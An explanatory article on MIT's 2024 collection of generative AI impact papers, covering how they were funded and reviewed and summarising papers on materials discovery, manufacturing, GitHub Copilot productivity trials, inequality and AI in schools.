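# An MIT Exploration of Generative AI: the 2024 collection of papers from MIT Press

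## How MIT commissioned, reviewed and published the papers

*An MIT Exploration of Generative AI: From Novel Chemicals to Opera* is an open-access collection of short papers about generative AI by faculty and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Generative AI systems learn patterns from existing examples and produce new text, images, sound, code or designs. Sally Kornbluth, MIT's president, and Cynthia Barnhart, then its provost, commissioned the papers in 2023. MIT Press released the first of them online in March 2024 and more later that year. That spring, MIT Libraries' *News from MIT Press* (2024) listed climate, medicine, education, the future of work, cybersecurity and the global economy among the topics.

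MIT calls these texts impact papers. They are short commissioned papers, written largely for people outside the authors' own field, about where some use of generative AI is heading or what somebody ought to do about it. The term comes from *Call for proposals*, the letter of July 13, 2023 that started the project, in which Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023) asked for ten-page papers that "articulate effective roadmaps, policy recommendations, and calls for action". MIT planned to send the papers to industry leaders, other universities, policymakers and the public.

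The impact papers don't fit a standard genre. Outside specialists check a peer-reviewed article before a journal publishes it, but MIT did not require this for the papers. A policy brief usually gives a decision-maker recommendations, often on behalf of an institution. Many impact papers also make recommendations, but they are the authors' own. In *Listening*, a letter to the campus, MIT's president listed the papers separately from an effort to promote policies for "broadly beneficial AI". The editor of a book normally plans its chapters so that together they cover the subject. Here faculty proposed whatever interested them and a committee chose among the proposals, so the coverage partly reflects who applied. Two of the funded projects deal with design and manufacturing. Both calls suggested cybersecurity as a topic, but no funded title mentions it.

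The papers' methods vary as much as their subjects. *Accelerated research about generative AI from MIT Sloan*, by Sara Brown, summarizes the papers with authors from MIT's business school. Those papers alone include field experiments with software developers, interviews with manufacturing experts and a review of existing research on inequality.

### Two calls and 43 grants

Faculty had about a month after the July letter to submit a one-page abstract and a brief budget request, which were due by August 15. The winners were to deliver finished papers by November 15. Kornbluth and Barnhart offered each project between $50,000 and $100,000.

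MIT received 75 proposals and funded 27. According to the September 2023 MIT News announcement *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*, it trimmed the grant range to between $50,000 and $70,000 a project. It also moved the deadline for the papers to December 15. The first-round teams therefore had about three months to write, and the AI systems they describe are those of autumn 2023.

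A committee of 19 faculty members from a dozen departments chose the winning projects. Three of them first read each submission. Four professors then made the final recommendations: the philosopher Caspar Hare, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, Dan Huttenlocher, who is dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, and Asu Ozdaglar, its deputy dean. Ozdaglar is also a named leader of two of the 27 winning projects, one on AI education and one on misinformation. Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of engineering, advised on the planning of the grant program and co-led a winning project on climate. Such overlap is hard to avoid when a university runs a competition among its own staff, and MIT News did not describe how the committee dealt with it.

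The committee judged one-page abstracts, and in most cases the teams had yet to do the work. A page is enough to judge a question and a team, but it can't show whether the evidence will hold up, which limits how much weight a reader can give the committee's approval. MIT News reported that committee members described the selected papers as the beginning of much more research.

Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023) issued the second call, *New call for proposals*, on October 24, 2023. They repeated the ten-page format and again expected to fund each project with $50,000 to $70,000. They particularly encouraged multidisciplinary teams working on education, scientific discovery, or design and creativity, and barred anyone who had been part of a winning first-round proposal. There was at least one exception to this rule. Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, is listed as a leader of two first-round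 projects and one second-round project.

In the second round, the same committee chose 16 of 53 proposals (30%), MIT News reported in *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars* in March 2024. Over both rounds, about one proposal in three received funding.

MIT News gave a range for each grant but no total. Forty-three grants of $50,000 to $70,000 come to between $2.15 million and $3.01 million, including $1.35 million to $1.89 million for the first round. The grants work out to $5,000 to $7,000 per printed page, but the money was also meant to pay for the research behind the papers. In the second call, Kornbluth and Barnhart described it as support for a term's work.

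Thomas Tull, a member of the engineering dean's advisory council, helped fund both rounds. He told MIT News that the aim was to "facilitate a meaningful public discourse on this topic". MIT News did not report how much he gave, and did not name him among the people who chose the projects.

### What "not peer-reviewed" means here

In the release letter of March 28, 2024, *AI Impact Papers*, Kornbluth (2024) called the first-round papers preprints. Kornbluth wrote that selected MIT experts had read them, but that none had yet gone through formal peer review. Kornbluth called the early release an "unusual step" and justified it by how fast the field was moving and how much was at stake.

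Experts other than the authors read the papers, but the letter doesn't specify who they were, how many read each paper, or whether they could insist on changes or stop a release. The committee, the expert readers and the publisher all belonged to MIT. Formal peer review normally brings in outside specialists, who have less reason to be lenient. The letter covers only the first round, and it is not known whether MIT experts read the second-round papers in the same way.

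The collection came out through MIT Open Publishing Services (MITops), which the press runs as a hosting and publishing service for partners, in this case the president's office (MIT Press, 2025). The MIT Press name can therefore mislead readers, who tend to take a university press's name as a sign that outside scholars have vetted a book. *The MIT Press launches MIT Open Publishing Services*, from MIT News, lists support for peer review among the services offered, along with copy editing, design, marketing and hosting. One of the first MITops projects, a series of teaching cases on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing, is peer-reviewed. The same service and web platform thus carry both peer-reviewed work and preprints, and readers can tell them apart only by the label on each item. The press's 2025 report, which features the collection, also quotes Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist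 and Nobel laureate, as saying that "the quality of publications is dependent upon peer review".

Readers can fairly infer from the MIT Press name that a faculty committee found the proposal promising, that MIT researchers were behind the project and, for first-round papers, that someone with relevant knowledge looked at the text. The name does not show that independent specialists checked the data or that MIT as an institution holds the views argued. The findings are also not necessarily final. Brown described all the papers as works in progress and noted that the team behind the experiments with software developers was still collecting data when its paper appeared. A later journal version of a paper, where one exists, is the better source.

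PubPub, the open-source platform that hosts the collection, puts a release number in a paper's web address, and authors can post revised releases, so anyone quoting a paper should note which release they used. A directory of civic technology lists *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, a first-round paper by Tsai, Pentland and colleagues, as release 1 and a second-round paper on cities as release 2. Permission to reuse the text also varies. One second-round paper carries a Creative Commons license that allows noncommercial reuse, while the authors' own copy of another is marked "All rights reserved", though both are free to read.

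### The subjects

The 43 projects fall into eight rough groups based on the titles of the winning proposals, though some would fit in more than one. Several teams changed their titles before publication. For example, the paper by Tsai and colleagues began as a proposal called "Direct Democracy and Generative AI".

| Subject | First round | Second round | What the projects took up |
|---|---|---|---|
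| Science, materials and engineering | 4 | 3 | New chemicals and materials; design and manufacturing; physics; drug discovery; textile engineering based on traditional lace (Svetlana Boriskina) |
| Health and aging | 1 | 1 | Generative AI in US hospitals; support for older people (Pattie Maes) |
| Work, business and finance | 5 | 1 | Programmers' productivity; inequality; workers' voice; matching people to jobs; financial advice as a test of what language models get wrong (Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross); generative AI as a base for other software (Michael Cusumano) |
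| Education | 4 | 2 | Schools; creative learning; language teaching; access to AI education; negotiation training; learning through reflection (Stefanie Mueller) |
| Arts and literature | 2 | 4 | Musical discovery; visual artists; the creative economy; live performance (Joseph Paradiso and Eran Egozy); the value of AI-generated art (Justin Khoo); style, citation and the right to one's own voice (Joshua Bennett) |
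| Information, democracy and the environment | 7 | 2 | Labels for AI content; the origins of training data; misinformation; racism; online deliberation; cities; privacy; climate; research integrity (Chris Bourg and colleagues at the MIT Libraries) |
| Language, agency and relationships | 3 | 1 | "Artificial intimacy" and what people become by talking to machines (Sherry Turkle); what agency means (Graham Jones and Arvind Satyanarayan); whether telling people that they are dealing with an AI works (Athulya Aravind and Gabor Brody); the science of language (Danny Fox, Yoon Kim and Roger Levy) |
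| Technical foundations | 1 | 2 | Explainable models of whole populations (Josh Tenenbaum and Vikash Mansinghka); new forms of machine vision (Ramesh Raskar and Tomaso Poggio); robust and reliable systems (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues) |

The humanities and social sciences are well represented for a project about computing. By MIT News's count, 11 of the 27 first-round proposals had at least one author from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences. The second round leaned further toward the arts, in line with the second call for proposals.

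### How many papers appeared

MIT funded 27 projects, but Brown counted 25 papers in the collection after the first release. The reason for the difference is unclear. Teams may have dropped out, merged or run late.

The second-round papers are harder to count. They were due at MIT Press on May 15, 2024, and Kornbluth expected to follow up with an announcement like the one for the first round, but none has been found. At least three of the papers came out. *Visual Artists, Technological Shock, and Generative AI* (Jones, Gupta and Ritchie, 2024) appeared on PubPub on August 28, 2024, with a note to the editors about a missing picture credit left in a caption. *Negotiation Coaching Bots* (Susskind, Dinnar and colleagues, 2024) came out as a preprint in September. *People-Powered Gen AI* (Williams, Beery and colleagues, 2024), about city governments' use of generative AI, appeared in the collection's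 section on social implications.

A fourth may be a paper by Cusumano, summarized in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a new platform for applications development*. It matches the title of a winning proposal, but that alone doesn't show that it is in the collection. The second round therefore contributed between three papers and 16, the number of projects MIT funded. With the 25 from the first round, the collection has at least 28 papers.

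### What came next

In February 2025 MIT launched a larger program, the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, which the Office of Innovation and Strategy leads and the Schwarzman College administers. Nearly 250 faculty members responded to its call for proposals, and MIT selected 55 of the 180 submissions, according to MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*, which describes the response as following in the wake of the impact papers. The 31% success rate is close to that of the second round. The consortium asked for research projects on high-impact uses of generative AI, whereas the earlier calls asked for ten pages addressed to the public.

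Business is also more visible in the consortium. Hundreds of researchers, business leaders, educators and students attended its first symposium on September 17, 2025, according to MIT SHASS's *What does the future hold for generative AI?*. Chandrakasan, by then provost, opened the event, and Kornbluth spoke about the technical and ethical challenges that faculty and companies would have to tackle, according to the MIT News article of the same title.

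The papers depend on PubPub, and for a while its future looked poor. Knowledge Futures, the non-profit that runs the platform, had planned to replace the existing version, PubPub Legacy, with a new one. In April 2025, Knowledge Futures' *PubPub Platform Update* (2025) postponed the old version's closing date from the end of May to January 2026. Two months later, a major funder declined to pay the second half of a promised grant. Knowledge Futures laid off many of its staff, and its *Not Enough* (2025) announced that PubPub Legacy would reach its end of life on December 31, 2026. According to a help page, Knowledge Futures' *PubPub Legacy*, anyone could still find and read the platform's publications after that date, but nobody could edit them. The loss to this collection would have been limited, since it would only have stopped authors from posting corrected releases there.

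That plan no longer holds. On January 12, 2026, Knowledge Futures announced in *A Path Forward for PubPub* (2026) that it had cut its server costs by more than a factor of ten. Money it had set aside to last through 2026 would now cover several more years, and groups could go on using PubPub without interruption. It dropped only the keystroke-by-keystroke editing history of documents, which fewer than 0.1% of users had ever opened, and kept versions and release histories. In April, Knowledge Futures (2026) repeated that it could keep PubPub running "for years into the future".

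The arrangement is not yet permanent. Knowledge Futures is trying to raise $300,000 for a fund to cover servers and other technical costs for the foreseeable future. It also wants to form a group of organizations that could host copies of the site, or take it over if the money runs short again.

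## Science, engineering and work

### From a proposed material to a tested one

The "novel chemicals" in the collection's title refer to the paper *Closing the Execution Gap in Generative AI for Chemicals and Materials*. The execution gap arises because AI models propose new molecules and materials much faster than laboratories can make and test them. Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, considers this gap the central challenge for autonomous laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out. "What good is it to design molecules we cannot practically test?" Coley (2026) asks in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

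A candidate substance has to get through several steps. A model proposes a structure, and a calculation estimates whether the substance would be stable. A chemist or a planning program then works out a recipe, and people or robots carry it out. Finally, the laboratory measures the product to check whether it is the intended substance and whether it works for its purpose.

Candidates drop out at every step, but the clearest numbers are for the energy calculation. In *A critical assessment of generative AI for inorganic materials discovery*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) computed the decomposition energies of 500 crystals from each of three generative models. A crystal's decomposition energy is its energy minus that of the most stable mixture of other compounds it could break down into. The manganese oxide Mn2O3, for example, could break down into MnO and MnO2. A crystal with a decomposition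 energy at or below zero is stable, and one slightly above zero may still be worth trying. Of the best model's crystals, 26.8% were stable, compared with 6.3% and 1.4% for the other two models.

For comparison with those rates, Szymanski and Bartel also tried two older methods. One fills known crystal structures with random combinations of elements whose charges balance. The other, ion exchange, starts from a stable compound and swaps in a similar element, such as lithium for sodium. The older methods reached 4.3% and 19.1%. Ion exchange also produced the most crystals that were both stable and new, ahead of all three AI models. No method found a stable crystal with an entirely new type of structure.

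The AI models did better at hitting a target property. One target was a band gap of about 3 electronvolts. A material's band gap affects how it conducts electricity and absorbs light. The best model came within half an electronvolt in 68.8% of cases, against 36.4% for ion exchange and 7.8% for random combinations. When the target was a very stiff material, the best model succeeded only 13.4% of the time. Szymanski and Bartel attribute this to a lack of examples, since fewer than 1% of known materials are that stiff.

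One remedy is to filter the first model's proposals with a second AI model, which predicts in seconds what the full calculation would take hours or days to work out for each material. With filtering, the highest stability rate rose to 48%. Filtering also helps the older methods, and random combinations with a filter found stiff materials more often than the generative models did without one. By August 2026, according to MIT News, such filtering had become the usual way to deal with unstable proposals.

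Knowing that a material's structure is stable does not tell researchers how to make it. MIT DMSE's *How generative AI can help scientists synthesize complex materials* explains that small changes in temperature or processing time can greatly alter a material, and that researchers have so far been unable to test millions of promising candidates. The article describes DiffSyn, an MIT model that suggests recipes. DiffSyn's lead author, Elton Pan, worked on zeolites, a complicated class of porous minerals, and expects the approach to extend to other materials. Pan told Labroots (2026) that the bottleneck is now finding good data for each class of material.

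Molecules have the same problem. Some take months or years to make, and Coley writes that AI's top-scoring designs often underperform once made. Coley's own system, SynFormer, designs a compound by first working out how to build it, which reverses the usual order, according to Schmidt Sciences' *A Shortcut Through Chemical Space*. This should reduce the number of designs that nobody can make, but it doesn't show whether the rest will work.

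Measurement can fail as well. Coley's example is the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for inorganic materials. Szymanski et al. reported its results in 2023, and a critique published the following year questioned what the lab had made.

By 2025 and 2026, laboratories had made only a tiny fraction of the materials that AI models had proposed, on either of two counts. Szymanski and Bartel found 485 papers with "generative" and "materials" in their titles, but only one experimentally validated material. Counting titles is crude, and many of those papers were probably never meant to lead to a laboratory test. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, reports that several hundred materials had been made, out of millions of structures that AI had identified as stable. The review counts AI methods in general, which may explain much of why its figure is higher.

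Coley wants more detailed planning of recipes and procedures, better sensing and interpretation of what happens during an experiment, and software that runs the instruments and adapts when something fails. Robots also need to handle sticky powders and viscous liquids. Coley would judge a laboratory by how quickly it learns rather than by how many experiments it runs, since many of them can be useless. The abstract for a Materials Research Society talk, *Finding a Path from "Promise" to "Performance"*, similarly warns that haste can cause problems for early adopters of autonomous labs.

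The 2026 article *From execution loop to reasoning loop in autonomous materials research* argues that execution is no longer the main problem. It says autonomous laboratories have largely closed the loop of planning, running and analyzing experiments, but lack the ability to turn results into new explanations and test those. Coley agrees that today's laboratories work quickly and reliably inside a well-defined search space, and calls them "fenced-in explorers". But the molecules society most needs are probably outside that space, where the execution gap remains.

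### What manufacturers wanted from AI

Factories have a similar gap. For *From Automation to Augmentation*, Alam, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) interviewed engineers, manufacturers, technology executives and entrepreneurs about what generative AI could do for them. The team included the mechanical engineers Faez Ahmed and John Hart and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.

At one of the world's ten largest carmakers, staff described how even a bracket passes back and forth between an engineer, who manages its requirements, and a designer, who makes the changes. Constraints can get lost at each handoff. Mistakes found late are expensive, and Alam and colleagues cite research that attributes 70% of a product's lifetime cost to early design decisions. The carmaker's experts wanted to ask AI which manufacturing processes would suit a part, or have it find one radius in a 60-page document.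 They had little interest in having it draw the bracket.

The shoe company New Balance had been developing generative tools for three years, but they had not yet made a practical difference to its design process. An image model can produce an attractive drawing of a shoe that no factory can build. The company has extensive data on materials, athletes' movements, fit and durability, but its staff said that shoes still break in ways their mechanical tests never predicted. A model trained on those tests would presumably miss the same failures. Comfort is even harder to predict because it depends on what a person feels.

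Alam and colleagues concluded that the tools of 2023 were too unreliable for this work, knew too little about manufacturing, and fitted badly with industry standards and existing software. They also listed weak reasoning, but that criticism soon became outdated. Better models help less with the other obstacles. Many factories still recorded machine downtime by hand, often on a whiteboard, and one carmaker interviewee expected companies to guard data on "even the most uninteresting of parts". To work around this secrecy, the paper suggests federated learning, in which each company trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's updates. This protects secrets, but it doesn't give a company with unusually good data a reason to help its competitors.

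The paper mainly distinguishes between automating work, where a machine takes over a worker's existing task, and augmenting it, where the worker does the task better or takes on new, more expert tasks. Alam and colleagues favor augmentation, citing history. American carmakers trained workers for new tasks as they mechanized, and the industry's employment tripled between the late 1930s and the 1960s while inflation-adjusted profits quintupled. From the 1970s, they argue, companies automated too many jobs that people did at least as well as machines and created too few new tasks, which hurt workers and did little to raise productivity.

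The line between augmentation and automation is blurrier in practice. Alam and colleagues hope that AI will let less-skilled workers do expert repairs, which would augment those workers but also give the experts cheaper competitors. The interviews are also weak evidence on this point, because the experts who said AI would be most useful as a "co-pilot" for skilled workers are skilled workers themselves. They may well be right about what makes a good shoe, but that doesn't show their employers would choose augmentation when automation is cheaper. Alam and colleagues are not optimistic about this. They recommend involving engineers and machine operators in developing the tools, but they expect that voluntary changes in corporate behavior probably won't stop a few large companies from controlling the technology, and that antitrust regulators will have to step in.

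Hospitals also have to fit AI into existing routines. *Implementing Generative AI in U.S. Hospital Systems* compares two kinds, narrow and generative. Narrow AI does one defined job, such as flagging possible fractures on X-rays. A hospital can test it on past cases with known answers and decide who acts on the flag. A generative system might both summarize patient records and draft letters. Its answers vary, a fluent summary can leave out an important fact, and a test on one task is weak evidence of how the system will do on another. The hospital therefore has to approve and monitor each use separately, and staff need time to check the output, which reduces the time saved. According to Brown, the researchers used the difficulties of both kinds to work out where AI might be most effective.

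### The GitHub Copilot experiments

Alam and colleagues wrote that augmentation already worked in programming, citing an experiment in which an AI assistant made programmers more than 50% faster. The assistant was GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 was an advanced form of autocomplete that read the code or comments a programmer was typing and suggested what might come next. Another paper in the collection reports a test of Copilot with people doing their ordinary jobs.

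*The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* previewed field experiments with 1,974 developers at Microsoft and Accenture, a consulting firm. The companies gave a random subset access to Copilot, and the researchers counted pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for review and a rough measure of finished work. At Microsoft, Copilot raised developers' weekly count of pull requests by between 12.92% and 21.83%, depending on the statistical method. The gain at Accenture was smaller, between 7.51% and 8.69%. The estimates were imprecise because many Microsoft developers ignored the offer and Accenture reorganized during the study. The results were statistically significant only when the researchers gave more weight to periods when the two groups' use of Copilot differed most.

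The later version, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), adds a third company, an anonymous electronics manufacturer. It covers 4,867 developers in all.

| Company | Experiment | Developers | Who got Copilot | Change in weekly pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept. 2022 to Apr. 2023 | 1,746 | 50.4%, chosen at random, some individually and some by team | +27.38% (12.88) |
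| Accenture | July to Dec. 2023 | 320 | 61.3%, chosen individually at random | +17.94% (18.72) |
| Anonymous company | Sept. to Oct. 2023 | 3,054 | Everyone, with random starting dates by team | +54.03% (42.63) |
| Combined | | 4,867 | | +26.08% (10.3) |

The first three rows show the original samples. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues later dropped 225 people, most of whom were not software developers.

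The combined estimate of 26% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, so Copilot probably helped, but the gain could be modest or very large. Cui and colleagues weighted each experiment by its precision, which gives Microsoft about 64% of the weight and Accenture 30%. The anonymous company had the most developers but gets only 6%, because its teams started within weeks of one another and left little time for a comparison.

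The 26% is also an effect on people who used Copilot, which is larger than the effect of offering it. In the first two weeks at Microsoft only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 brought this to 42.5%, and soon afterward the company ended the experiment early because the control group wanted Copilot too. A plain comparison of users with non-users would mislead, since keen developers may differ from the rest in other ways. Cui and colleagues instead started from this equation:

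y_it = βD_it + μ_i + γ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the output of developer i in week t, and D_it switches from 0 to 1 once the developer first uses Copilot. The term μ_i accounts for lasting differences between developers, and γ_t accounts for events, such as holidays, that affect everyone in a given week. The last term is random noise. The researchers estimated β, the effect of Copilot, using only the differences in adoption that the random offer produced. Roughly, if an offer raises average output by 10% and gets 40% of people to use the tool, the effect per user is 25%. This assumes that the offer doesn't affect the output of people who ignore it.

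More pull requests could mean more bad code, and Cui and colleagues did not see the code itself. At Microsoft, the share of code that reviewers approved rose by about 10% after developers adopted Copilot, and other signs of quality did not clearly change. At Accenture, the share of code that compiled successfully fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues also report a separate Accenture experiment that broke down when a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was negative and extremely uncertain, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

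Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the team registered the trial only after the fact. But it published the unflattering results along with the good ones, and random assignment makes the trial much better evidence than a customer survey. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* keeps the 26.08% estimate and adds to the abstract that results vary across experiments.

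These results don't give a usable estimate for the coding agents of 2026. Copilot suggested the next few lines while a person wrote the program. An agent can take a written request, change many files, run the tests and submit the pull request itself. Cui and colleagues used pull requests as their main measure, and could treat them as a fairly stable unit of work because each company had settled habits about their size. Once an agent can produce dozens in an afternoon, the count is a poor measure of useful work, and reviewers' time may be the scarce resource. The gain from agents could be far above 26%, or checking their work could cancel much of it. The experiment's design still applies to agents, as does its finding that access doesn't guarantee use. Between 30% and 40% of the developers never tried a tool that was already built into their software.

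### Inequality and worker voice

At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and seemed to gain more from it. This finding is relevant to *Generative AI and the Future of Inequality*, in which MIT Sloan professor Nathan Wilmers reviews research on how generative AI will affect the labor market. According to Brown, Wilmers asks in particular how its effects will differ from those of earlier technologies.

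Generative AI could narrow differences in pay. Industrial robots mostly displaced factory workers, whereas generative AI also affects well-paid professions. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that it can perform tasks found in over 80% of American jobs, especially those that require advanced degrees. Within a job, it often helps the weakest workers most. In a study of customer support agents that they also cite, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average, and the gains came mainly from newer staff. If pay follows output, the pay gap between beginners and experts should shrink.

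The argument depends mostly on that last "if", which is also its weakest part. These studies measure people who already have a job. An employer whose juniors become more productive might hire more of them or decide it needs fewer. The gains could also go to the owners, especially if a few companies control the technology, as Alam and colleagues fear. Inequality could then widen even as beginners catch up with experts. Weaker workers don't always gain the most, either. Cui and colleagues mention a study of entrepreneurs in which the most productive benefited most.

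AI may also change who gets hired. A New Balance interviewee said that attractive sketches in a beginner's portfolio no longer reveal talent, because software can now make them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Market Matching*, by Justin Kaashoek and two MIT Sloan professors, examines the same problem in AI-written résumés, cover letters and job postings. If employers can no longer judge ability from an application, they may rely instead on experience or personal connections, which beginners lack.

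*Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, by Thomas Kochan, Ben Likis and colleagues, is about who gets a say in such changes. In Brown's summary of the paper, input from workers makes it more likely that an organization will use generative AI effectively and that jobs will improve. The first claim assumes that workers know things about their tasks that managers and software vendors don't. The Copilot experiments fit this well. Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage adoption, but use still leveled off at a little over 60%. Cui and colleagues had only anecdotes to explain why the other developers declined, though those developers could have told the company their reasons.

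The second half is harder to defend, because using a tool effectively doesn't always lead to good jobs. Management may ask workers how a tool could save time, get excellent answers, and then cut staff. Workers who expect this have good reason to keep quiet, so the company loses the knowledge it wanted. Consultation therefore works best when workers have some power over what happens next, through a union or a binding agreement on layoffs. The carmakers' history is somewhat encouraging, since their long expansion continued after the landmark labor negotiations of the late 1930s. But car sales were booming for much of that time, and companies can share gains more easily when they need more workers anyway.

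## Education and the arts

### What to let ChatGPT do

The collection's paper on schools covers the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot reached students before schools had decided what to do about it. The paper's authors are Eric Klopfer, who designs educational games and simulations; Justin Reich, a former history teacher who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab; Hal Abelson, a computer scientist; and Cynthia Breazeal, MIT's dean for digital learning. They describe reactions among educators that ranged from enthusiasm to "fatigue, bitterness, and pessimism", with many people feeling some of both. Optimists and pessimists agreed that they were scrambling to adapt.

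Much of the early worry was about cheating. In Nadis's *K–12 education in the era of generative AI*, Klopfer says he wants to change that conversation because the rest of the world has AI tools and students need to learn to use them well. Reich adds that bans mostly encourage students to find ways around them.

Reich does accept some limits, and compares them to rules on calculators. Teachers can keep calculators out of class until students are good at arithmetic, then allow them so that students have time for harder problems. This rule is easy to apply because arithmetic is a fairly separate skill. Writing is harder to set rules for because teachers assign essays partly to make students think, and a student who has ChatGPT write the essay skips that thinking. There is no obvious age at which someone has finished learning to think, so a school would have to decide assignment by assignment.

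*Generative AI and K-12 Education*, a newsletter summary by Think Ahead With AI, lists the paper's main recommendations as cautious experimentation, equitable access, and collaboration among educators, policymakers and industry. Few people would object to these, but they leave the difficult choices to schools.

Klopfer says more specifically that students should use AI to make things. The example is Aptly, a tool that Abelson developed with an engineer and two undergraduates. A student might ask it for a phone app that translates whatever the student says into several languages, with a button for each. Abelson points out that if a computer can write any program a child describes, schools have to rethink what they teach about computing.

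### Resnick's objection to AI tutors

Mitchel Resnick's group at the MIT Media Lab developed Scratch, a programming language in which children build games and animations. In the paper *Generative AI and Creative Learning*, Resnick objects that AI tutoring systems limit learners' choices and favor problems with a known right answer. He would rather children use AI in projects they choose themselves.

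The best-known advocate of AI tutors is Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy. Bailey's *AI Tutors* describes Khan's hope that they will give each student direct instruction and immediate feedback, so that students can work at their own pace and master more than they would in a traditional classroom. The case is serious because a child who is stuck on fractions may need that kind of help, and few children would choose fractions for a personal project.

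Education researchers use "instructionism" for teaching by direct instruction and "constructionism" for learning by building things. Rismanchian and Doroudi report in *Learning by Co-constructing with Stupid (but Useful) Generative AI* that Resnick thinks AI can serve both approaches but is more compelling for constructionism. Resnick's reason is that constructionism is the better approach to education in general, so readers who don't already believe this have little reason to accept the conclusion about AI.

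Resnick has a lot in common with Klopfer and colleagues. Constructionism comes from Seymour Papert, who complained in 1980 that schools used computers to "program the child" when children should be programming computers. Reich put the same choice to a panel in 2023, with "AI" in place of "computer". They differ mainly over who decides when to use AI. Klopfer and colleagues write for schools, which have a curriculum to teach and rules to set, so they leave that decision to the teacher. Resnick wants the learner to have more of that choice. Withholding a tool until students know the basics makes sense in a math class, but it's awkward in a project, where a child will want to use whatever helps finish it.

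Rismanchian and Doroudi use two terms from statistics to explain why the argument over direct instruction and open-ended projects persists. Direct instruction has high bias, meaning that it oversimplifies what learning is, but its results are fairly consistent. Open-ended projects have high variance, so some students learn a great deal and others get lost. Resnick's alternative therefore depends heavily on having someone there to notice the students who get lost.

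Rismanchian and Doroudi also offer an argument for projects that doesn't depend on Resnick's philosophy. A tutor's mistakes are harmful because the student can't recognize them, but mistakes in a project can be useful. When they asked ChatGPT for code to draw a sheep, the drawing had disconnected ears, legs and body. A beginner who couldn't have written the code from scratch can see what is wrong with the sheep and learn some geometry by fixing it.

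The argument depends on the AI making mistakes, because a model that gets the sheep right the first time leaves the child nothing to fix, and models have been improving. The best model that Rismanchian and Doroudi's team tested on drawing problems of this kind solved only 20%. A newer model, OpenAI's o4-mini of April 2025, correctly drew an eight-pointed star that its predecessor had failed to draw, but it failed on the next pattern.

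### What the learning studies found

Studies published since 2023 support the worry that AI lets students skip thinking. Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu reviewed many of them in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a 2025 report for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and so has little reason to exaggerate the harm. In one experiment, high school math students with AI completed more practice exercises, but on a later test they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The harm was greatest for the weakest students. In experiments with people learning to program in Python, AI most harmed those who knew the least at the start, and its users thought they had learned more than their graded work showed.

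The math result fits Reich's calculator rule well. It is weaker evidence for Resnick's case against AI tutors, because the harm came from AI that lacked teaching safeguards, which a well-designed tutor would have. A six-week pilot in Nigeria suggested that tutoring in English by a language model could be cost-effective, although the strongest students gained most and those from poorer households gained least. AI tutors can apparently teach some things, so Resnick's objection has to rest on what they leave out.

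Children who choose their own projects can still take all their ideas from a chatbot. Walker and Vorvoreanu found that students who use AI for creative work can try out ideas faster and produce more complete results, but also tend to fixate on an idea and produce less original and less complex work. In one study where students had to improve a toy, the more useful they found ChatGPT, the more they overestimated the quality and originality of their work.

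Averages across many studies are less informative than they look. One analysis of 69 experiments found a large benefit from ChatGPT, but almost a third of them were about language learning, and the measures of higher-order thinking were students' own reports. Other researchers have found a small benefit, no meaningful effect, or harm. There are few studies of schoolchildren and no long-term data. Walker and Vorvoreanu advise teachers to introduce AI only after students have mastered the basics, and then as a supplement.

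### What the education researchers did next

In August 2024, Reich's lab published a poster of ideas from interviews with teachers (MIT Teaching Systems Lab, 2024). One Washington, D.C., teacher shows students how to have AI rewrite the abstracts of academic papers at a ninth-grade level, so they can tell which papers are worth using as sources. The lab also suggested that schools set up student advisory boards on AI.

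A longer guidebook, *A Guide to AI in Schools: Perspectives for the Perplexed*, followed in fall 2025, with input from more than 100 students and teachers. It compares its task to writing "a guidebook of aviation in 1905", as quoted in MIT SHASS's *Helping K-12 schools navigate the complex world of AI*. Reich regards the teachers' ideas in it as hypotheses, some of which will turn out to be wrong. Schools have erred before by spending heavily on smartboards, which research has not shown to improve learning, and by teaching students not to trust Wikipedia.

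In 2023 the four researchers drew up a road map with steps toward a "brighter future" for AI in education. Two years later Reich said, "We're fumbling around in the dark." The later position is more defensible because the studies disagree, but it is less helpful to a principal who needs a policy by September. Alongside the guidebook, Reich and the journalist Jesse Dukes made a seven-part podcast, *The Homework Machine*, partly because peer review takes too long to help schools with immediate problems.

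Klopfer, Breazeal and Abelson also wrote a policy brief with three colleagues. MIT Open Learning's *What you need to know about AI in the classroom* discusses the brief and suggests that classroom AI is probably not very good if teachers and parents had no part in refining it.

Klopfer's views have also moved close to Resnick's. In *Centering Students in Learning About- and With- AI*, Klopfer and Bosch accept that AI tutors should have a place in schools, but complain that the technology tends to set the goals in most current designs. They favor curricula in which students build things, such as an image classifier that helps foragers avoid poisonous mushrooms. One such curriculum, Day of AI, has had more than 2.2 million users. Neither that figure nor Klopfer and Bosch's evidence that learners value making original projects shows how much students learn.

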